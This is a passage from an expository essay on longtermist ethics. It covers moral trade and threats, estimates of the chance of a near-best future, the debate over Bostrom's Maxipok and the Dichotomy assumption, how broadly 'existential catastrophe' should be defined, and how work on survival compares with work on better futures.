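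The utilitarians might not believe the threat, because the majority would gain nothing by carrying it out once the utilitarians had refused. But a technology that made contracts unbreakable could also let people bind themselves to their threats. People who care most about what happens to others would be the most vulnerable. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

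If people do carry out threats, the damage depends on how much bads weigh relative to goods. In an example from the essay, carrying out threats uses up 1% of all resources. If goods and bads have equal weight, the future is worth at least 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

Laws against blackmail exist, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that threats that destroy moral value are easy to define, or that all groups would agree to ban them. Ord raises a milder version of the problem, in which someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts doing so in the hope that vegetarians will pay them to stop. Ord thinks this can't make moral trade harmful overall, because vegetarians would stop making such offers. Refusing to pay protects much less against someone who has committed to doing harm.

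Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these points into a forecast for each type of theory, assuming that some people pursue the correct view and are free to trade.

| If the correct theory ... | Mostly-great future if people carry out some threats? | If nobody carries out threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ceiling, subtracts bads from goods before applying it, and gives bads no extra weight | Likely | Likely |
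| Is the same, but gives bads much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| Has a ceiling and counts goods and bads separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Has no ceiling and gives bads no extra weight | Uncertain, and unlikely if other linear views want incompatible things | The same |
| Has no ceiling and gives bads much more weight | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The last column seems to overstate the prospects on theories that count goods and bads separately. On those theories, misery in one star system can ruin an otherwise joyful universe, and threats are not the only cause of misery. A minority might pay everyone else not to mistreat digital servants, but this would have to work almost everywhere.

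### What could block agreement or trade

Humanity could have good moral views, or willing trading partners, and still fail to reach a mostly-great future. Extinction is the clearest example. Competition between groups might also shape the future regardless of what people want. False ideas could spread because they are catchy, and some might make their believers unwilling to listen to anyone else. An early lock-in could also leave later generations unable to produce a mostly-great future, even if they wanted to.

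Concentrated power is another obstacle to trade. Suppose one person in 10,000 would come to hold the correct view and act on it. If 100 people picked at random control the world, there is only about a 1% chance that the group includes such a person. If a million people share control, about 100 of them will be such people. Without trade, the expected share of resources devoted to the correct view is one ten-thousandth in both cases. With trade, the second case is better because the minority almost certainly exists and can bargain for more.

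Voting could also prevent trades. Most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which the majority don't value but a minority value highly. A future majority might likewise ban something it finds pointless but that is, on the correct view, more valuable than anything else. People might also vote to show loyalty to a group rather than to support what they think is best.

A bargain may also be easier to reach early. People who are not yet rich mostly want things that take few resources by cosmic standards, so it would be easy to satisfy them and leave the rest to others. Once everyone has those things, they may start competing for galaxies. People today also don't know what they would want after long reflection, which might make them more willing to agree on a fair procedure.

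### Reaching the target by accident

If nobody aims at the good, it would be a remarkable coincidence for society to hit a narrow target. Self-interest could still lead society there if what is good for each person closely matches what is best overall. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker, not their benevolence. Similarly, the world has become much richer even though hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world rich.

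Moorhouse and MacAskill identify one set of views on which people who pursue their own good could bring about a near-best future. On these views, the best future is the one with the most wellbeing, and goodness is a quality of experience that people recognise when they feel it. People seeking their own good would therefore find their way to the same wonderful experiences.

They give these views some credence but don't think anyone should be confident in them, and even if the views are true, self-interest might not lead to a near-best future. The best experiences may require a mind so different from ours that no human could have it and remain the same person, just as a human can't know what it is like to be a bat without becoming one. A selfish person also has no reason to create extra happy people, and may have a reason to create digital servants with bad lives. Some things, such as the beauty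 of nature, might be valuable without being good for anyone.

People might also produce valuable things as a means to other ends. For example, almost any plan for the future involves gaining knowledge. But someone who reads to be well informed will own far fewer books than someone who wants as many books as possible. Goods produced this way could make a future very good in absolute terms but still far from the best.

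### The chance of a near-best future

*Convergence and Compromise* doesn't give a precise value for *p*, the chance of a near-best future. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill writes that humanity is "very unlikely" to reach a near-best future by default and would have to try very hard to find out what is best. The essay does estimate the expected value of the future if humanity survives, at 5–10%. MacAskill used to put that estimate below 1%, raised it to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments for convergence and trade, and lowered it slightly after studying them further.

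Expected value and *p* can differ because a future may fall between ordinary and near-best. If utilitarians control 8% of the universe and use it perfectly, while everyone else's share is worth nothing, the future has a value of 0.08 on a linear theory. If that outcome were certain, expected value would be 0.08 and *p* would be zero. Compromise between groups with linear values tends to produce futures like this, so it can raise expected value substantially without making a near-best future much more likely.

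A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so if no future is worse than extinction, *p* can't exceed expected value divided by 0.9. An expected value of 5–10% therefore limits *p* to at most about 6–11%. If some futures are worse than extinction, *p* could be higher for the same expected value, because the good futures would have to make up for the bad ones.

In the two-outcome model, a near-best future is worth 1 and an ordinary one is worth *m*. Different combinations of *m* and the probability of a near-best future can have the same expected value. Each row below has an expected value of 8%, given survival.

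| Value of the ordinary future (*m*) | Chance of a near-best future (*p*) | Share of expected value that lock-in destroys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 3.2% | 38% |
| 0.08 | 0% | 0% |

Someone can accept MacAskill's estimate and still not know whether locking in an ordinary future would be an existential catastrophe, because that also depends on whether the expected value comes from a small chance of a near-best future or a large chance of a mediocre one.

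By definition, a very well-informed observer gives humanity a one in ten thousand chance of doing better than a best feasible future, so for this observer *p* is at least one in ten thousand before anything is locked in. This is far too low to matter if an ordinary future is worth 0.01. But on a linear theory, a common-sense utopia around one star is worth about 10⁻²², so even this small chance is more than enough to make locking in that utopia a catastrophe.

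Above the floor, *p* depends mostly on whether different minds would converge on the correct view. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives broad convergence a 20% credence, and thinks a near-best future has a 30% chance with it and a 0.1% chance without it. Their overall *p* is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 6%. If ordinary futures are worth 0.01, this person would estimate that locking one in destroys about 86% of expected value. Someone certain of broad convergence would put the loss at 97%, and someone certain there would be none would put it at 9%. All three could agree about how good the ordinary future is and how society is likely to behave in each case, and disagree only about whether there is a moral truth that can motivate people.

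## Whether preventing existential catastrophe is a good enough goal

If humanity survives this century, its future could be anything from poor to near-best. People who want the long-term future to go well can therefore try to make survival more likely or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Some philosophers have argued that people with this aim should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe. Whether this is good advice depends on which futures count as catastrophes and how much the other futures differ in value.

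### Maxipok and Beckstead's adjustment

The advice to minimise existential risk grew out of Bostrom's (2003) argument in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters much more than speed. He wrote that for utilitarians, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Utilitarians also have a reason to want technology to advance quickly, because each year that humanity fails to settle space, it loses the happy lives that distant star systems could have supported. But if a settled future would last a billion years, for example, starting it ten million years late loses only about 1% of it. A one-percentage-point rise in the chance of never settling space causes the same expected loss.

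Bostrom later turned this into a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intended it for people acting out of an impersonal concern for humankind, and called it a rule of thumb at best. The rule does not distinguish between OK outcomes, although they might differ greatly in value.

In a 2013 essay on the astronomical waste argument, Beckstead accepted that the long-term future matters most but questioned the step from there to Maxipok. Curing a child's blindness helps the child and may very slightly speed up economic development. Bostrom had good arguments that benefits like these matter less than existential risk. But some actions, instead of providing either benefit, change the world's "trajectory", Beckstead's word for how wealth, happiness, science and culture develop over time. The framing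 of the US Constitution was one such change, because the men who wrote it could easily have written something else and it is now hard to amend.

Preventing extinction would also change the trajectory, and by much more. Beckstead granted that it would do more good than a shift in social norms that made the future a millionth better. But a bigger problem may be harder to solve or already have plenty of people working on it, so it isn't always the better one to work on. Beckstead therefore proposed a broader principle, that what matters most is how well the path-dependent parts of the far future go. These are the parts that could easily have turned out differently and are hard to change afterwards.

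Later writers often use "trajectory change" more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes* uses it to mean a lasting improvement to the long-term future by means other than preventing existential catastrophe. In this sense, nothing can be both a trajectory change and a reduction in existential risk, so the boundary between them depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined.

Bostrom replied to Beckstead that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be true, but eventually leaves only "do what is best", which helps nobody. He added that existential risk already includes many trajectory changes, because getting permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential catastrophe. He acknowledged, however, that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that people need a more complicated calculation if many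 equally plausible futures lie in between. Bostrom thought that good civilisations might drift towards the best outcome, but allowed that global values and coordination could vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome could vary with them.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi supply that calculation in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare an action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they could have used. Value is measured from the level of an existential catastrophe, so a catastrophe counts as 0. The other symbols are:

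- *P*b and *P*x, the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline and under the action;
- *K*b and *K*x, the expected value of the future under each, given that humanity avoids existential catastrophe.

The expected value of the future is *P*b × *K*b under the baseline and *P*x × *K*x under the action. The difference between them is the action's overall impact, and it splits into two parts:

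*P*x*K*x − *P*b*K*b = (*P*x − *P*b)*K*b + *P*x(*K*x − *K*b).

The first part, (*P*x − *P*b)*K*b, is the action's existential impact. It is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the baseline value of a future without catastrophe. The second part, *P*x(*K*x − *K*b), is the trajectory impact, which comes from making futures without catastrophe better or worse.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from these weapons this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

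Suppose there are no other risks, and the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government. Then *P*b = 0.99, *P*x = 1, *K*b = 1 and *K*x = 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, a loss of about 4%. Someone following Maxipok would still form the government, because it makes existential catastrophe less likely and a 5% loss is far too small to count as one. The government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

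The formula's division of the total is slightly arbitrary when an action changes both factors. Multiplying the change in survival by *K*x instead of *K*b, and the change in value by *P*b instead of *P*x, would give 0.0095 and −0.0495, with the same sum. A more serious limitation is that the formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If an action replaced a permanent regime of torture with painless extinction, it would have no existential impact and no trajectory impact, though nearly everyone would think it made a difference. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom also mentions that the simple concept of existential risk leaves out futures worse than nothing.

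MacAskill and Assadi use the split to state Maxipok precisely as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Maxipok is false in the world-government case, where the best choice, leaving things as they are, has no existential impact.

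### Dichotomy

Maxipok would be safe to follow if surviving futures hardly differed in value. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption behind this "Dichotomy". Under Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe has a probability distribution with two sharp peaks, one at or near zero and one at some high value, with little probability between them. The distribution must keep this shape whatever people do, so no action can move a future outside the two peaks.

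Maxipok follows from Dichotomy only if people can meaningfully change the chance of landing in the lower peak, and if differences within each peak are tiny compared with the distance between them. MacAskill and Assadi accept both assumptions, so they argue against Dichotomy.

If Dichotomy were true, the world-government case could not arise as described. A civilisation 5% worse than the upper peak would lie between the peaks, or so close to the upper one that the loss hardly mattered. The new government could reduce expected value by 5% only by creating a 5% chance of a nearly worthless future. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then fall from 99% to 95%, so someone who followed Maxipok would also reject the government.

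Dichotomy does not follow from the claim that the target is narrow, though the two are easy to confuse. If default futures were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 in value, the target would be narrow, because none of them would be mostly-great. But Dichotomy would be false, and improving a future from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple its value. So a fussy view of value can make Maxipok a worse guide, because it leaves a lot of room for improvement among likely futures.

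Dichotomy is hard to believe on its face, because a permanent world dictator could make society as bad as possible, as good as possible or anything in between. Supporters can reply that surviving civilisations tend towards the best outcome, that value has a low upper limit, or that the best use of resources is vastly better than any other. MacAskill and Assadi find none of these arguments strong enough.

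Another defence of Maxipok doesn't rely on Dichotomy. Perhaps the effects of everything except existential catastrophe fade over the very long run, so that only preventing catastrophe makes a lasting difference. Whether early decisions could last that long is a separate question, but this defence supports a different rule from Maxipok. If everything fades except extinction, then even a worldwide dictatorship eventually fades, and people should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives, a rule MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS. Max-PS gives no reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a civilisation of human origin would still exist if AI systems killed every human and carried on without them. Few people who favour Maxipok would want to give up alignment work.

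### Divided resources

The first of MacAskill and Assadi's two general arguments against Dichotomy is that different groups may control different parts of the universe. Suppose the best use of resources is at least a thousand times better than any other likely use, and value is proportional to resources. If the groups that pursue the best use control 30% of resources, the future scores about 0.3. Depending on their share, it could score anything from nearly 0 to 1. Even if good societies drift towards the best, some groups might belong to societies that don't. Individuals could also split their own wealth between selfish aims, real moral value and mistaken moral causes.

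If the groups divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, a small gain in support for better moral views beforehand could raise the best groups' share from 30% to 31%. That would make the future about 3% more valuable without changing the chance of survival. Losing that one percentage point wouldn't be a drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so preventing the loss doesn't count as reducing existential risk.

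If value has a low ceiling, even a small share of resources might bring the future close to it. But MacAskill and Assadi argue that dividing resources could still do harm, because the other groups might produce bad things as well as things of no value. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the result could be anything from fairly good to dreadful, depending on how much each group controls.

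A reader of the article replied that division among a very large number of groups would support Dichotomy. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of putting its resources to the best use and otherwise produces nothing. With ten equal groups, the future's score would average 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. With a million groups, it would almost certainly fall between 0.099 and 0.101. Surviving futures would have practically the same score, so surviving until the division would matter most.

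This would be a good reply if the groups succeeded or failed independently, but they probably wouldn't. They would all descend from the same society, and many would inherit its moral beliefs and its mistakes. If the correlation between any two groups' success were only 0.1, the scores with a million groups would vary about as much as with ten independent ones.

People could still change the average even if the averaging were perfect. Anything that raised every group's chance from 10% to 11% before the division would raise the future's score from 0.1 to 0.11, and with a million groups the gain would be almost certain. The reader also suggested that the average would be hard to influence. That may be true, but supporting it would take evidence about how societies change, which the number of groups doesn't provide.

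### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi's second general argument is that nobody should be sure of Dichotomy, and that this uncertainty tends to make Dichotomy false of the distribution people should use. Averaging a distribution that has two peaks with one that is spread out puts a good deal of probability in the middle.

An invented example shows how this can affect a choice. Someone gives Dichotomy a credence of one half. They think that every surviving future is worth 1 if Dichotomy is true, and that the values of surviving futures are spread evenly from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5, if it is false. The chance of survival is 90% either way. One project would raise that chance by one percentage point. Another would raise the average value of surviving futures by 0.02, but only if Dichotomy is false.

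The survival project is worth 0.01 if Dichotomy is true and 0.005 if it is false. The other project is worth 0 if Dichotomy is true and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 if it is false. With a credence of one-half in Dichotomy, the survival project has an expected value of 0.0075 and the other project has a higher one, 0.009. With a credence of three-quarters, the expected values are 0.00875 and 0.0045, so the survival project is worth nearly twice as much.

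The calculation assumes that as much is at stake if Dichotomy is false as if it is true. If the best futures were a thousand times more valuable given Dichotomy, that possibility would dominate the sum, and one should act almost as if Dichotomy were certain. MacAskill and Assadi consider whether any of the three grounds for Dichotomy would make the best futures so much more valuable.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that moral realism doesn't guarantee that civilisations drift towards the best, because people, like the immortal dictator, could know the moral truth and ignore it. They are replying to someone who might think that this drift happens only if realism is true, and that much less is at stake if it is false. They are unsure how to assess the claim about stakes.

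A low ceiling on value doesn't give Dichotomy extra weight either. MacAskill and Assadi check several ways of putting theories with and without a ceiling on a common scale, including variance normalisation and assuming that both agree about some ordinary difference, such as the badness of a stubbed toe. None of these methods makes the best futures worth more on a theory with a reasonably low ceiling than on one without a ceiling.

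An extreme gap between the best use of resources and the rest raises the stakes if we scale the theories to have the same variance or to agree on how bad a stubbed toe is. MacAskill and Assadi distrust this result because it again lets the most extreme hypothesis dominate the average. They add that the argument from divided resources would still apply.

The uncertainty argument makes it hard to defend ignoring trajectory impact altogether, but it doesn't show that trajectory impact is usually large. The result in the invented example depended on a project that could improve surviving futures by 0.02, and people who favour Maxipok may doubt that anyone can find such a project.

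### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the expected-value definition with Ord, responded in January 2026 to *Against Maxipok*, the summary posted by MacAskill and Assadi (2026). Cotton-Barratt first objected that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that people should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules.

On this account, MacAskill and Assadi are attacking "strong Maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should adopt Maxipok as their guide. Cotton-Barratt also rejects strong Maxipok. He had argued against it before, while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other rules may be more effective. For instance, someone might reduce existential risk more by following a rule of building trustworthy institutions than by trying to estimate the risk directly.

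Cotton-Barratt also doubted that Bostrom would have accepted MacAskill and Assadi's exact version of Maxipok. That version is false if even one near-best action in a very important decision has a poor existential impact, so an example such as the world government is enough to refute it. But people already knew that rules of thumb have exceptions, and they need a better rule before they give this one up. Cotton-Barratt thought the article suggested some promising alternatives but did not argue that pursuing them would work better than following Maxipok.

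MacAskill and Assadi suggest replacing the goal of preventing existential catastrophe with the goal to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". They also suggest that people work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their proposals include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, treaties that lapse unless countries renew them, and more public discussion of moral questions before anyone makes permanent decisions.

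These proposals are sensible, but the replacement rule takes more judgement to follow than Maxipok, because people have to know which lock-ins are good. Another reader of the summary observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. If people with different values have to cooperate, they could achieve more with a cruder rule that they all accept than with a better one that they dispute.

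That advantage is greatest when "existential catastrophe" means something like extinction. Under the expected-value definition, people can't tell which outcomes are OK until they have decided how valuable ordinary futures are, and the three countries would disagree about that too. It is hard to see how maxipok could be both easy to agree on and sensitive to everything of value.

### Where the line falls

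Cotton-Barratt's remaining objection is the most important for ordinary futures. Strong Dichotomy is implausible, but a weaker claim might be enough to make Maxipok a good guide. The weaker claim is that, of the things people could lock in that would predictably take humanity away from the best outcomes in the long term, most would leave a world less than 10% as good as it would be without them. If so, most of these lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and people who followed Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

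Cotton-Barratt accepts that "most" leaves room for exceptions. In one, a civilisation that does good things with its resources has to share the universe equally with one that doesn't, so about half the value remains. In another, a world government makes everything 5% worse.

The number of exceptions matters less than how much of the total loss they account for. Suppose there are ten possible lock-ins, all equally likely and equally easy to prevent. The table gives two invented cases.

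| How much expected value the ten lock-ins destroy | Share of the total loss from catastrophes, 90% threshold | Share of the total loss from catastrophes, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight destroy 95%, one 60% and one 5% | 92% | 99% |
| One destroys 95%, one 60% and eight 5% | 49% | 79% |

In the first case, Cotton-Barratt's claim is true, and preventing only catastrophes would deal with almost all of the problem. In the second, the claim is false because eight out of ten lock-ins are minor. But at the 50% threshold, those eight account for only about a fifth of the loss, so Maxipok would still be a fairly good guide unless minor lock-ins were much more common or much easier to prevent.

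The weaker claim also depends on how good the alternatives are. If a surviving humanity can expect 5–10% of the value of a best feasible future, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, a lock-in must score below 0.005–0.01 to leave less than a tenth of that. On a linear theory, a common-sense utopia around one star falls well below this limit, but a future that scores 0.05 does not. If the worlds without such lock-ins would score 0.6 on average, however, the limit rises to 0.06 and the second future falls below it too. Cotton-Barratt's claim is therefore most plausible for someone who holds a fussy view and also thinks that humanity would do well if it kept its options open.

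Some of the disagreement disappears once both sides use the same definition of a catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction, an 80% chance of locking in an ordinary future worth 0.01, and a 10% chance of a near-best future worth 1. The expected value is then 0.108. One project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point without changing the relative odds of the two futures in which humanity survives. Another leaves the chance of extinction the same and shifts one percentage point of probability from the ordinary future to the near-best one.

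| Project | Gain in expected value | Fall in the chance of catastrophe if only extinction counts | Fall if the ordinary lock-in counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0.0012 | 1 percentage point | 0.11 percentage points |
| Improving the surviving futures | 0.0099 | 0 | 1 percentage point |

If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the second project has only trajectory impact. Someone who follows Maxipok will therefore choose the first project and achieve about an eighth of what they could have achieved, so the example looks like a clear case against Maxipok. If the ordinary lock-in also counts as a catastrophe, Maxipok favours the second project, and nearly all of that project's impact is existential.

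On the expected-value definition, the ordinary lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe, even at the 90% threshold, because it reduces expected value from 0.108 to 0.01. It doesn't count on MacAskill's stricter standard of near-zero value, because 0.01 is well above the limit of 0.001. So in this example, a critic and a defender of Maxipok could agree about every probability and value, choose the same project, and still disagree about whether Maxipok gives the right answer.

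Changing the threshold for an existential catastrophe can't settle the whole dispute. No reasonable threshold would count a 5% loss of value as a catastrophe, and MacAskill and Assadi think that losses and gains of that size are worth a lot of effort. They still disagree with Cotton-Barratt about how much of the value that people can influence lies in these smaller changes.

### What to call an ordinary lock-in

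The best reason to call some ordinary lock-ins existential catastrophes is that people who worry about existential catastrophe mostly worry about the value that would be lost over the whole future. If an ordinary lock-in would destroy 91% of that value, it seems arbitrary not to count it as an existential catastrophe because its inhabitants would be comfortable. Greaves writes that the point of discussing existential catastrophes is "essentially evaluative", meaning that people discuss them because they would be so bad.

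A name can also draw attention to a loss that nobody would otherwise notice. Victims of a permanent dictatorship would know that something had gone wrong, but people in a common-sense utopia might never think about the futures they had given up. Calling the lock-in a disappointment would not encourage anyone to prevent it.

But the term would then be far from its ordinary meaning. "Existential" suggests that something's existence is at stake. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint even when the term is applied to dictatorships, and thinks the broader concept would ideally have another name. She also suggests that what is at stake might be the existence of a flourishing future for humanity. This works well for a dictatorship but not for common-sense utopia, which almost anyone would consider a flourishing future.

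Scholars who use the term broadly also tend to have grim outcomes in mind. The review *Extinction of the human species* includes extinction, irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios". Ord counts cases in which humanity's potential is almost completely destroyed. The example quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* is a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves room only for "some very minor types of flourishing". A hundred billion wonderfully happy people would be flourishing in more than a minor way, even if they had only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

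In *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*, legal researchers Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked how people understand and use the term and how this might inform lawmakers, according to the Legal Priorities Project, the research group they belonged to. Courts often give the words of a statute their ordinary meaning, so usage can have practical consequences in law. If a law required a government to prevent existential catastrophes, few voters would expect it to apply to a peaceful and prosperous society that had failed to settle other galaxies.

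A narrow term also makes it easier for people with different values to agree. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, contrasts Bostrom's definition with one that covers only threats to our whole species' existence. The species definition has objective criteria, whereas Bostrom's is "thoroughly normative". Two people with opposite views about the value of a galactic civilisation can agree about whether humans have died out, but they can't agree about whether a common-sense utopia is an existential catastrophe, because that depends on how valuable a galactic civilisation would be.

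Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make this a political objection. They argue that the field mostly defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, and that it measures value using utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. They consider it undemocratic to speak for all of humanity while relying on the values of a few. In an earlier version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2021) propose separating the study of extinction from the ethics of different forms of society. They also warn that exceptional measures to prevent catastrophes can be dangerous. The warning is especially relevant here because, if a pleasant world counts as a catastrophe, someone could try to justify drastic action against a society that nearly everyone in it wants to keep.

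However, a descriptive definition doesn't remove the disagreement about values. Greaves points out that people with different values can agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or the reverse. She doesn't think either is clearly better for discussion. Some people deny that extinction would be very bad, so a definition based on extinction wouldn't give everyone a shared priority.

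One compromise, which Greaves discusses, is to replace some of the evaluative language in the definition of existential catastrophe with a description of the events that seem most important in practice. Such a definition might list extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable tyranny, which people with very different values already fear. It would leave out common-sense utopia, and could also leave out disasters that nobody had thought of.

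*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* suggests another way to keep the term narrow, which is to treat many permanent setbacks as early extinction. If humanity collapses and can never recover enough to leave Earth, it will die out much sooner than it could have, and that accounts for most of the lost value. But a common-sense utopia that stayed in the solar system would also die out much sooner than a civilisation spread across the stars. The term would therefore again cover the ordinary futures that a narrow definition is supposed to exclude.

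Finally, a useful category has to exclude something. In the example with the two projects, existential risk is 10% if only extinction counts and 90% if the ordinary lock-in counts too. Somebody who heard the second figure would probably imagine a world in ruins, although eight-ninths of the risk is that everyone lives well but misses something better. On the fussiest views, almost every likely future would be a catastrophe, and the word would no longer help people pick out the worst dangers. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* warns against this sort of "concept creep".

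It seems better to keep "existential catastrophe" for extinction and losses that resemble it, at least in public discussion and in law. People can describe an ordinary lock-in by how much expected value it would destroy, which is more informative than either label. The broader usage does little harm among people who already use the expected-value definition and state their threshold.

Relabelling alone can't change what people ought to do first. In the table of two projects, the gains in expected value are 0.0012 and 0.0099 under both definitions, because the definition affects neither the chances of the different futures nor how good they are. A new label changes behaviour only if people apply an old rule to it without checking whether the reasons for the rule still hold. For example, people might accept that preventing existential catastrophe is the top priority because they are thinking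 of extinction. If they then count locking in an ordinary future as an existential catastrophe, and conclude that preventing it must also be a top priority, they have changed the meaning of the term partway through the argument. Showing that preventing an ordinary lock-in deserves the same effort requires comparing how much value each kind of work could save with the same resources.

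## Comparing work on survival with work on better futures

MacAskill's two factors, Surviving and Flourishing, offer a simple way to make this comparison. In Forethought's *Supplement*, MacAskill and Trammell write *S* for the chance of surviving this century and *F* for the value that a surviving humanity can expect. A catastrophe in their sense leaves almost nothing, so the expected value of the future is roughly

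*S* × *F*.

As an illustration, MacAskill supposes that *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 8% of a best feasible future, and people can raise that figure by working on either factor.

### The size of the two problems

If people removed every risk of catastrophe this century, *S* would rise to 1 and the future would be worth 0.1, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. If they instead ensured that a surviving humanity reached a best feasible future, *F* would rise to 1 and the future would be worth 0.8, a gain of 72%. On these numbers, the second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

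In general, solving survival gains *F*(1 − *S*) and solving flourishing gains *S*(1 − *F*), so the ratio of the second to the first is

*S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)].

The numerator equals *S* − *SF* and the denominator equals *F* − *SF*. Both subtract *SF*, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when *F* is below *S*, which means the lower factor is the bigger problem.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
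|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.47 |

The second, third and fourth rows come from MacAskill and Trammell, who think these rows cover a reasonable range. They lean towards the higher ratios and settle on about 100. The last two rows reverse the ranking, making survival the larger problem. The fifth is for someone with an easygoing view, who expects a surviving humanity to get 90% of the best feasible value. The sixth is for someone who agrees with MacAskill about *F* but thinks humanity has only a 5% chance of surviving the century.

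The two gains in the first row, plus the 8% that humanity can already expect, come to 82%. The other 18% requires solving both problems, because the two factors are multiplied together. If *F* were 1, solving survival would be worth 20% of the best feasible value instead of 2%. Anyone who expects other people to succeed in improving the future therefore has a stronger reason to work on survival.

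The ratio also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The earlier example had a 20% chance of extinction, a 72% chance of a locked-in common-sense utopia worth 0.0001, and an 8% chance of a near-best future. The ratio in that example is about 36 if the utopia counts as survival, but close to zero if it counts as a catastrophe, because preventing the utopia from becoming permanent then counts as survival work.

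### What one more unit of effort achieves

The largest problem isn't always the best one to work on. Solving flourishing would mean guaranteeing an outcome so good that a well-informed observer now expects humanity to beat it only one time in ten thousand, and nobody has a plan to do that. Real projects change *S* or *F* a little. At *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, an extra percentage point of *S* adds 0.001 to expected value, and an extra point of *F* adds 0.008. A project to improve surviving futures is therefore the better choice if it raises *F* by more than an eighth as much as the same money would raise *S*. On the easygoing numbers, that threshold rises to nine-eighths.

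To estimate how far the money would go, MacAskill and Trammell use a framework that is standard in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. It has three parts:

- scale, the value of solving a given share of a problem;
- tractability, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve;
- neglectedness, which determines how large a percentage increase one extra dollar makes.

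Multiplying scale, neglectedness and tractability gives how much good an extra dollar does. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. They treat the differences in neglectedness and tractability as roughly cancelling out.

Taken literally, that makes work on flourishing about 100 times better than work on survival. Yet they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". Their caution is reasonable, because all three figures are guesses and they consider tractability the least certain. But the two kinds of work would be equally good only if flourishing were 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable than survival, a much larger gap than they think likely.

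They also argue in general that tractability rarely differs by that much. Suppose each doubling of resources solves another 10% of a typical problem. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only 1%, so solving a tenth of it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. If a problem were ten times more tractable, a single doubling would solve all of it. Both cases are unusual, so most problems that seem tractable at all should differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100.

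The argument about doublings works only for problems on which effort makes some progress. If nobody can predict which reforms would improve the far future, extra money might achieve nothing or make the future worse, and the argument doesn't rule this out.

### Demand for survival and demand for flourishing

Most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but very few care what happens to distant galaxies. US government agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million when deciding how much to spend on safety. MacAskill and Trammell infer from this figure that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they think clearer signs of danger would prompt some of this spending. They see no comparable demand for better uses of space.

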